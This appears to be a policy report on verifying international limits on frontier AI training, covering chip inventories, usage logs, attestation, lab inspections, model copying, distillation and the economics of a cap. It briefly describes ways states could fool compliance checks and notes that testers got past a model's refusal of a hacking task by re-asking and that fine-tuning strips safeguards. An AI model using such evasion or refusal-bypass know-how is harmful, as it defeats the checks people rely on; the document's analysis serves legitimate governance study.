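All this depends on two preparations, which Baker himself calls tall orders. Somebody has to develop a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and states have to set up a first, incomplete system with the authority to expand. The first is most of the problem. If inspectors could check a chip without learning anything else, the objection about secrecy would largely disappear, in AI as in any other field. Baker's argument shows that governments have tolerated having a rival's inspectors physically close to their secrets, but not that anyone can build the equivalent of a soft cover for a computer.

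### Counting chips and checking logs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later paper by Baker and several colleagues, describes six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. States could begin using these human sources with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to cheat the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

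A chip inventory is the simplest technical check. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives each state 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. The state then files a register of the chips' types, locations, serial numbers and connections, and updates it every 90 days. The limit of 16 is based on the size of the training runs MIRI wants to control. Sixteen H100s would take a week to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for its ban.

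Inspectors can check a register of chips by counting them, as they counted missiles, but the count doesn't show what the chips are computing. A rival also learns how much compute the state has and where it is, which would help in planning an attack, though Washington and Moscow accepted that risk for their missile bases.

Usage logs are meant to fill this gap. The operator records every job, and inspectors check that the recorded jobs account for all the computing the site could have done, using power meters to estimate the total. This works poorly at a very large site. A data centre the size of New Carlisle would need four days for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations, which is 1.1 per cent of its year. The estimate would therefore have to be accurate to about 1 per cent to reveal the run, but programs vary by much more than that in how efficiently they use chips.

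Inspectors can do better by picking recorded jobs at random and repeating them to see whether they give the recorded result. If a share p of the recorded computation is false, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.1 per cent of a facility's records are false, checking 280 at random leaves a cheating state less than a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. That is a small number of checks for a site of this size, but the calculation assumes that a false record always fails. Running the same model twice on the same input doesn't always give exactly the same output, so inspectors would have to allow some mismatch, and a determined state could design false records to pass. The computers that rerun the jobs also need the developer's data and model weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes rerunning the jobs on small clusters that both sides can physically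 guard.

### Chips that report on themselves

In hardware attestation, the chip itself produces evidence of what it runs. When it loads a program or a model, it computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the hash with a secret key installed at the factory. An inspector can confirm that the signed hash came from that chip and that nobody has altered it, but can't reconstruct the file from it. To find out whether the program or model was permitted, somebody still has to examine it or run an agreed test on it, ideally inside a sealed system that reports only yes or no.

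Having chips sign records of their own use would in principle reveal less than any other method, but both governments would have to trust that the chips had no hidden back door. The state being checked would also hold the chips, and its engineers may be able to extract the signing keys and sign false records. Many existing chips would need replacing. Scher and colleagues think that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two.

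*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check what a data centre is used for without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which copy a light signal without electronics, would go on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, and a device would hash everything that passes. An inspector could later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check it against the rules. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, by the paper's estimate.

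This design is meant to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of a forbidden run, so it would not necessarily reveal that the run had taken place. It covers only the cables, and a pocket-sized drive can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so the parties would also need guards at the doors.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Until such devices exist, people would have to do much of the checking, and the MIRI draft relies heavily on them. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would first have to give the inspectors access to all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an agreed list. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. At every declared site, cameras, power measurements and repeated jobs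 would supplement their visits. If doubt remained about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The rule about switching chips off is important because it lets a government settle doubts about a cluster by shutting it down, without disclosing anything more about what it was doing. The government would lose that computing power, which may be acceptable for a few sites but not for a large part of the economy.

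The draft is weaker on military and intelligence sites, where it gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues include this to make the agreement easier to accept. But a government would find it easiest to hide a violation at these sites, and the automated checks don't work yet. Their precedents are also only partial. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but they report to an American agency, not to a rival country.

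AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, walk through the data centres and question the staff. The proposal needs no new technology. Most of the monitoring already exists because companies record experiments and computing jobs for their own purposes, and inspectors could use AI systems to search the records. It also wouldn't need an enormous inspectorate, because there are about eleven companies near the frontier.

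Inspections could also enforce rules that chip monitoring can't. A halt to frontier development would have to cover research into better algorithms, which may use little compute. Inspectors who read the code and talk to the researchers could see whether a team was working on a banned method or letting AI systems design their successors without supervision. The MIRI draft also bans some research, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so interviews could reach a fair share of them.

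Inspecting a whole lab would show a rival nearly all of the lab's secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that the rival can get most of them anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their findings and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. States can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks and tamper with hardware before delivery. If one country pulled ahead, its methods would soon leak and the other would catch up.

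Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the American frontier with far fewer chips. This suggests that the leading companies' methods were not well protected, though independent discovery and published research could also explain much of it. If secrets last only a few months, an inspection that reveals them does less harm than it seems to.

Still, the reply covers only part of what inspectors would learn. A thief gets fragments, often late and without knowing which ideas worked, whereas an inspector with access to the logs would see every failed experiment and why it failed. He would also learn how the company defends its network, which could help his government break in after the agreement ended. And many of the secrets in a data centre belong to its customers, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose work doesn't circulate among AI researchers.

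What inspectors learn would also be most useful to a state with a hidden project, because better methods reduce the number of chips it needs. Honest parties would keep their agreement not to use this knowledge, but a cheat could use its rival's best ideas on its own secret hardware. Whole-lab inspection would therefore make violations at known companies easier to detect but hidden projects elsewhere more dangerous.

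AI Frontiers compares the plan to Russian and American inspectors counting warheads by hand at each other's bases. Those inspectors counted the warheads under soft covers, and neither country let the other read its warhead designs. Nuclear inspections are therefore a precedent for letting a rival's inspectors into a facility, but not for letting them read the files there.

### Three inspections or seven

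The MIRI draft and whole-lab inspection are both based on the assumption that more access makes an agreement stronger. Daley argues that better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. His main example is the 1963 dispute over whether a complete ban on nuclear tests needed three inspections a year or seven.

The inspections were necessary because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments left 50 events a year unexplained. If inspectors chose events at random, three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If a country carried out five secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 28 per cent with three visits and 55 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious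 events, but neither three nor seven visits would make detection close to certain.

Science didn't settle the argument, because each side could use it. An explosion inside a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of the ban treated this as proof that the Soviet Union could cheat undetected. Supporters replied that it would be very hard to dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and hide all the other signs. Both arguments relied on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering. Besides the gap between three and seven inspections a year, the two governments still disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. In the end they left underground tests out of the treaty.

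Daley expects similar arguments about a compute threshold. Opponents could describe every imaginable way of hiding a training run and demand that the system detect them all. Meeting that demand would take more intrusive monitoring, which would make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

AI adds to that fear. An analyst might combine a series of simple compliance reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data it hands over today.

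The two-state model shows this effect. In that example, A needed a 0.39 chance of detecting cheating, and B could safely reveal enough to give A a 0.60 chance. Suppose new software makes the same records 25 per cent better at exposing cheating but twice as revealing of B's secrets. B now hands over half as much, and A's chance of detection falls to 0.60 × 1.25 ÷ 2, or about 0.38, so the deal is no longer possible even though A has a better monitor. Suppose instead that a filter removes half the secrets from the original records but makes them a fifth less useful for detection. B can then hand over twice as much, and A's chance rises to 0.60 × 0.8 × 2, or 0.96.

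Daley is right that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder, but the effect depends on whether the improvement adds more to detection than to spying. His remedy, which he calls "filterability", is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected and kept. The scanner at the Soviet missile factory did this for one measurement. For AI, Daley cites research that has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, but he says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a hostile state.

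He therefore works through an agreement on advance warning, which can work with weaker checks than a cap or a halt. Companies would keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories, and inspectors would ask for access only if there was a discrepancy.

### Twenty years of preparation for the test ban

Governments eventually agreed on how to monitor underground tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Building the network of about 300 sensor stations took more than two further decades. Baker reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, although the treaty has never entered into force because several required states have not ratified it. The technical work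 succeeded before governments had resolved their political differences, so negotiators could discuss a tested system rather than argue about hypothetical instruments.

AI verification can't take that long, because the pause in Gan's model stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that most of the methods it reviews need years of research before anyone could use them. Daley recommends short rounds of testing, at first by each country separately or by unofficial groups. In these tests, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would find out what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

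Some of the groundwork has started. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, examines what the two countries could verify together, drawing on their past cooperation. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

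The superpowers began with satellites and accepted inspectors 15 years later, once they had some experience of keeping agreements with each other. An AI agreement on advance warning could also build up gradually, starting with declarations and chip counts. But a cap or a halt adopted in the next few years would have to start with foreign inspectors reading code and logs, because the less intrusive devices would not be finished. The two governments would then be granting the deepest access when they trusted each other least. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could fill in for years while engineers develop something better.

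## Copying and the spread of finished models

Inspectors who read a laboratory's code are trying to stop a forbidden training run. If they fail, the finished model is a file that the developer can copy as often as it likes, whereas each additional bomb needs its own fissile material.

A technology can spread as knowledge, as the means of building something, or as the finished product. Knowledge has leaked from both nuclear and AI laboratories, but finished AI models spread far more easily than finished bombs:

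| What spreads | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how to build | Good physicists could work out a basic design by the 1960s, but practical skill is harder to acquire | Researchers publish much of it, and the rest tends to leak |
| Means of building | Enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing plants, which take years to build | Tens of thousands of chips, which a developer can buy, smuggle or rent |
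| Finished product | No state is known to have sold a bomb | Anyone can download models a few months behind the best on sale |

### A bomb design from open sources

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb. The laboratory wanted to know how far a small country could get without access to secrets. The physicists in this Nth Country Experiment, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and later Robert Selden, had no weapons experience and could use only unclassified sources. They communicated with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody could accidentally reveal a secret through a facial expression (National Security Archive, 2025).

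The physicists could have designed a simple uranium bomb much sooner, but chose a plutonium bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a metal core, because it was a more interesting problem. They completed the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson recalled a senior Livermore scientist telling them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

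Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts this. Livermore's reviewers, who had better computer programs, got different results from the physicists on two important numbers and thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Government censors have blacked out the reviewers' conclusions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy about the basic design offers little protection, but weak evidence that three beginners could design a reliable weapon. The three were also unusually able, from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

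Even if the design was sound, the imaginary country would still have had to build the bombs, and the main expense was the plutonium. Livermore estimated that making five to ten such bombs a year would require a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process its fuel. These would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, and running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year.

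### Atomic spies and the Khan network

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it. The historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that the Soviet project still ran two years late. Its scientists had promised a bomb for 1947 but tested their first in August 1949. Trouble with plutonium production shut their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

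Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, says in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) that spying saved the project one or two years at most. He had reason to play down the spies' help, but the Federation of American Scientists cites similar estimates of about two years. In 1945, Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. The head of their programme reckoned that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. By these estimates, the uranium saved at least half as much time as the spying.

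A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network sold centrifuges, stole the knowledge of how to make bomb material, which is more useful than a bomb design. In 1974, while working as a translator at a Dutch plant, he had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan the next year with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978 and had enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). So it took roughly ten years to turn stolen designs into bomb material, even with a government's full support and European companies selling the parts.

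Libya, one of Khan's customers, never built a bomb. It paid the network more than $100 million and received centrifuges, parts and the design of a Chinese bomb. It had also imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, enough for roughly 300 bombs. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship bringing parts for another 1,000 centrifuges. When Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, it had not enriched any uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya's advanced centrifuges had arrived without their rotating parts, and that Libya lacked the ability to make weapon components.

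Pakistan and North Korea had the knowledge and built bombs, but the need for material added years to each programme. It also kept Libya from building a bomb and gave other governments bulky cargoes to intercept. James Frank, who edited Livermore's report on the Nth Country Experiment, said that stolen blueprints convey some basic facts but that understanding is much harder to transfer. People can run a finished AI model without such understanding.

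### How soon anyone can download a frontier model

Many companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, so most of the models that spread don't have to be stolen. The best of these open-weight models are mostly Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open model lags by finding when a closed model on public sale first matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives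 a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The true gap is probably wider. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

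Open-weight models lag closed ones by somewhat longer in dangerous skills such as hacking, though the gap seems to have shrunk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, from October 2026, put the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, near the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

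Even when open models lag closed ones by only a few months, the difference in ability can be large. In April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and its comparison does not show when open models will match them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can download an equally skilled model without safeguards.

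### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights could shorten the lag to almost nothing. According to Tunguz, the weights of Kimi K3, a large open model, consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer in about 37 minutes.

RAND, an American research institute, has drawn up a five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers working for capable governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. The report relies on two unnamed sources, but if they are right, the world's two leading AI companies could not reliably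 stop a determined state from stealing their weights.

Theft also evades the usual ways of checking a cap on training. A state that steals a model gets the product of a very large training run without doing one, so neither satellites nor a register of its chips would show anything unusual. Better security at the laboratories would therefore help enforce an agreement as well as protect trade secrets.

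According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord studied the leaks from the Manhattan Project and concluded that even Los Alamos-level security would let key ideas out, leaving rival AI teams close behind. His argument concerns ideas, which people can carry in their heads. Weights are easier to guard in one respect, because they are too big to memorise and have to leave on a drive or through a cable. But a spy who takes the weights gets the finished model, whereas the Soviet Union still needed four more years of work after receiving Fuchs's description of the bomb.

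### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

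In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost.

The agencies' evidence doesn't establish that much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

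The quantities suggest that distillation plays a more modest role. The agencies speak of billions of text fragments, while a large training run uses tens of trillions. Even 20 billion fragments would be only 0.1 per cent of a run on 20 trillion. Good answers to hard problems are much more useful than average text, especially in the later stages of training, so distillation may well save a follower months of research. But the follower still needs chips to train a capable model of its own first.

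Distillation would be hard for an agreement to control because it looks like ordinary commercial use of a model. A cap on training runs would still let companies sell access to their models, and any customer could train another model on the answers. Companies can watch for suspicious accounts and give them weaker answers, as the agencies recommend, but they can't prevent distillation entirely without giving up most of their sales.

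### A violation that nobody can reverse

A state can usually undo a nuclear weapons programme, as South Africa and Libya did. Even the enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer locate in Iran is limited, and the stock can grow only if Iran enriches more.

Information was the only part of Libya's nuclear programme that nobody could take back. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive material, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form and therefore easy to pass on. Other buyers may still have those files, but they need fissile material to use them. An AI model file, by contrast, is the finished product, and it runs on chips already in use all over the world.

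A government that admitted to a forbidden training run could delete the model's weights in front of inspectors, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy. If someone had already published the weights, deleting the government's own copy would achieve nothing. AISI calls the release of a dangerous open model a "persistent and irreversible" risk, because the developer can no longer monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

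Safeguards built into the model don't solve this. The United States developed electronic locks for its nuclear weapons and shared the technology with the Soviet Union, so that a stolen weapon would be hard to use. But Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove an AI model's safeguards by training it a little further. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without any further training, by asking again a few times.

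Inspectors enforcing a ban on a model therefore have to detect the training run before it ends. Suppose they visit a site every 90 days and would recognise any forbidden run in progress. A run that takes 90 days will always coincide with a visit. But a site with as much power as New Carlisle could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days, and a visit would have only a 4 per cent chance of falling within that time. Periodic inspection works for a centrifuge plant that needs a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but here it would almost always come too late, so the largest sites would need continuous monitoring.

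Stopping a run just before the end may not be enough either. Developers save the weights at regular intervals during training so that a hardware failure doesn't erase all their work. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and inspectors halt a run of 2 × 10²⁶ when it is three-quarters complete, the saved weights have already had 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training. They will be less polished than the finished model, but they are over the limit and their owner can copy them.

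Inspectors who find a forbidden model soon after training might still contain it if they control every cable and door at the site. This could work against a company that broke the rules without its government's knowledge. But a government that had planned the violation would make a copy as soon as it could.

### What a copy can and cannot do

A copied model still needs chips to run on. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory at one byte per parameter takes about 35 H100s. That is far fewer than the 63,000 needed to train a model the size of Grok 4 in six months, but more than the 16 that the MIRI draft treaty would let anyone keep outside declared sites.

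Serving many users takes far more computing power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion fragments of text a day. If its models use an average of 50 billion parameters for each fragment, this would take about 93,000 H100 chips running continuously, or fewer if Fireworks can reuse earlier calculations. A state that stole a frontier model could start using it at once, but to use it across its economy or armed forces, it would need the same kind of data centres as everyone else. Other governments could count those data centres or refuse to supply the chips.

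Controls on chips offer much less protection when a small amount of computing is enough to do harm. AISI tested models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Each attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though neither model completed the attack. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

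The hardware barrier also falls with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a state uses a new model, but they can't keep older models away from criminals.

Copying doesn't advance the frontier by itself, which is the main reason an agreement between the leading developers could still be worthwhile. If they stop at a certain level of capability, copying can spread models at that level to everyone else, but it can't produce more capable ones. The parties would have to choose the level on the assumption that many others will eventually have such models too.

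However, a state can train a copied model further, and a cap that counts each training run separately would miss this. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a state downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ to train. The state could add another 9 × 10²⁵, keeping its own run below the limit, and end up with a model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. To prevent this, the cap would have to count all the computation used to train a model, including any done before the model was copied.

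The parties could also restrict publication, but this would sacrifice some of the benefits of open models. Open models let a hospital or a government keep its data on its own machines and allow safety research that requires access to the weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Leaks make agreement easier in one way, because a state gains less by cheating if its rivals will soon have a copy of the resulting model. In the two-state example, A needed a 0.39 chance of detecting an attempt when success was worth 10 to B. If leaks halved that gain, a 0.11 chance would be enough. This helps only when the cheating state wants an advantage over its rivals. If the forbidden model is dangerous no matter who has it, each leak adds to the damage.

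## The economic value of what is given up

An AI model that an agreement prohibits is also a product its owner could sell. States that gave up nuclear weapons lost some security or prestige but hardly any income, whereas a cap on AI training runs would restrict one of the fastest-growing businesses in history.

### What the nuclear treaties cost

A nuclear arsenal generates no revenue. The US Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost about $95 billion a year from 2025 to 2034. A state that never builds a bomb avoids this kind of expense, and its industries lose no customers.

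Civilian nuclear technology earns money, and governments used it to make restraint attractive. In December 1953, President Eisenhower presented his "Atoms for Peace" plan to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became much of a fuel bank, and the United States mostly supplied reactors and training through its own agreements with other countries. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, traces the later laws and institutions of nuclear control back to Eisenhower's speech.

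Article IV of the NPT formalised the exchange. It recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, provided the party keeps its promise not to acquire weapons, and it commits the parties to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge. Japan and South Korea built large nuclear power industries on these terms. But peaceful nuclear aid also spread skills and equipment useful for making weapons. Canada supplied a reactor to India, for example, and the United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967.

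The exchange was possible because nuclear power stations don't need bomb material. Most of them run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, so a ban on uranium enriched to 90 per cent costs an electricity company nothing.

In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions, a civilian use that did need a bomb. Article V of the NPT therefore promised that the nuclear powers would provide such explosions as a service, at low cost, while keeping the devices. No other state received one, because the method proved dirty and uneconomic. But sharing what a dangerous technology produces, without handing over the technology, could work better for AI than it did for nuclear explosives.

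Even the industry that the NPT protects is fairly small. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers. Nuclear plants generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would be worth about $160 billion at an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour.

### What AI earns

Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, now take in almost as much. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that their combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion in late September.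 The combined run rate is therefore about $150 billion, but because both companies are growing so fast, their revenue over the past twelve months was much lower.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend far more than they earn. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, a third more than its current run rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Cloud companies will use much of this money to pay for data centres they are already building, so adding it to their own investment would count the same data centres twice.

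AI's contribution to economic growth is harder to measure. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4 per cent of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth. This category includes much that is unrelated to AI, and many of the chips are imports, which the national accounts subtract elsewhere. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries to grow. And the figure mostly captures the building of data centres and little of the productivity that AI adds to the firms that use it.

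### How the income changes the bargain

Frontier AI development may pay for itself, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal to stop a profitable activity must offer some benefit other than saving money. Companies and investors that earn money from AI also have a reason to oppose restrictions. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation. Missile manufacturers also lobbied against arms control, but they sold to the government, which could order something else from them. A government that agreed to halt AI development could not replace Anthropic's customers in the same way, and the company would still owe money for its data centres.

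The industry is not united, however. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI, and says the company will back them with substantial money. He is asking for rules despite Anthropic's huge commitments, though testing requirements would cost the company far less than a halt.

A state that cheats could gain economically as well as militarily, as Dasdan stresses, but secrecy limits the commercial gain. If a developer sells a model far better than the cap should allow, its customers and rivals will wonder how it was trained.

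Better algorithms provide some cover. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a run that exceeds the cap by a factor r produces a model that looks

8 × log₂(r) months

ahead of what the cap allows. A developer that trained at twice the limit would seem to have an eight-month lead in algorithms, which is believable. At ten times the limit the lead would be 27 months, and the developer would have a lot of explaining to do. It could still use the larger model in secret for research or weapons design. So small violations are the ones that a company could sell openly, while large ones make more sense for a government that doesn't need the sales.

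Commercial income therefore harms coordination mainly by making governments less willing to sign an agreement and more tempted to leave it. Governments refuse or withdraw openly, so inspectors can't help with either problem.

### A technology with many purposes

A 2025 AI Frontiers article draws a broader conclusion from AI's commercial importance and argues against the nuclear model. The most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon, it argues, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Most uses of AI will be commercial, it argues, and many military uses will be tasks such as decision support. The article recommends working through bodies that already govern particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Hatz finds the same objection in several other critiques of the nuclear analogy.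 O'Keefe, who wants to control chips, accepts that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than enriched uranium and calls this the most glaring difference between them.

This is a good argument against banning AI, but the main proposals wouldn't ban it. An agreement could restrict only training runs above a certain size, leaving existing models on sale and exempting narrow systems, such as those that forecast the weather or read medical scans. Chemistry has even more uses than AI, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention controls a short list of substances. Existing regulators would also miss part of the problem. An aviation regulator can examine an autopilot, but it has no say over a company that trains a general model before anybody has decided what to use it for.

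Unlike the limits on chemistry and nuclear power, limits on AI would restrict the products in greatest commercial demand, since customers pay most for the best models. Few businesses need nerve agents, and no power station needs bomb-grade uranium. But the same AI model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an attacker. A cap based on the size of the training run would not separate the valuable models from the dangerous ones.

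### What a cap would forgo

A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose an agreement freezes training runs at their current maximum size. Compute in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made each operation about 2.8 times as productive. Together they multiply the effective size of a run by 14 each year. Under a cap only the 2.8 remains. If capability rises by equal steps each time the effective size doubles, developers would progress at

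ln(2.8) ÷ ln(14) ≈ 0.39

of their usual speed. After two years under the cap they would have the models they would otherwise have had after a little over nine months.

To put this in dollars, suppose that without an agreement the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would triple in each of the next two years, from $150 billion to $1,350 billion. It has at least tripled every year since 2023. How much of this growth a cap would prevent depends on where the growth comes from. The first column below attributes all of it to better models. The second assumes that better models triple revenue over the two years and that wider use of existing models triples it again.

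| Agreement | Revenue after two years if all growth needs better models | Revenue after two years if wider use contributes equally |
|---|---|---|
| None, or advance warning only | $1,350 billion | $1,350 billion |
| Cap at today's largest run | $350 billion | $690 billion |
| Halt to frontier development | $150 billion | $450 billion |

By the end of the second year, a cap would cost the two companies about $660 billion to $1 trillion in annual revenue, though they would still be earning at least twice as much as they do now.

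The tripling is the largest uncertainty, because growth may slow for reasons unrelated to an agreement. Developers might also find fewer new algorithms if they could not test them in larger runs. But they could make up some of the loss by letting models reason for longer, which a cap on training allows. Revenue is also a poor measure of what society would give up. It leaves out the benefit to people who use AI for free and the delay to any medicines or discoveries, but it also leaves out the money saved on larger training runs and any harm the delay prevents.

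Both companies in the table are American, so a cap would cost the United States more in sales than it would cost China. Washington might want something in return, such as closer inspection of Chinese sites, though a cap would also save it the expense of staying ahead.

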